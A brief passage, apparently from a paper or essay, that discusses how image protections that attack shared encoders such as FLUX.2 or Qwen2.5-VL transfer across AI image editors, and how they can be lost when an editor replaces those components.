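Shared components reduce this disadvantage for a while, because an attack on the FLUX.2 encoder or Qwen2.5-VL works against several editors. But the owner can't stop developers from replacing those components, and a user who switches to a newer editor may get past the protection without knowing it was there.
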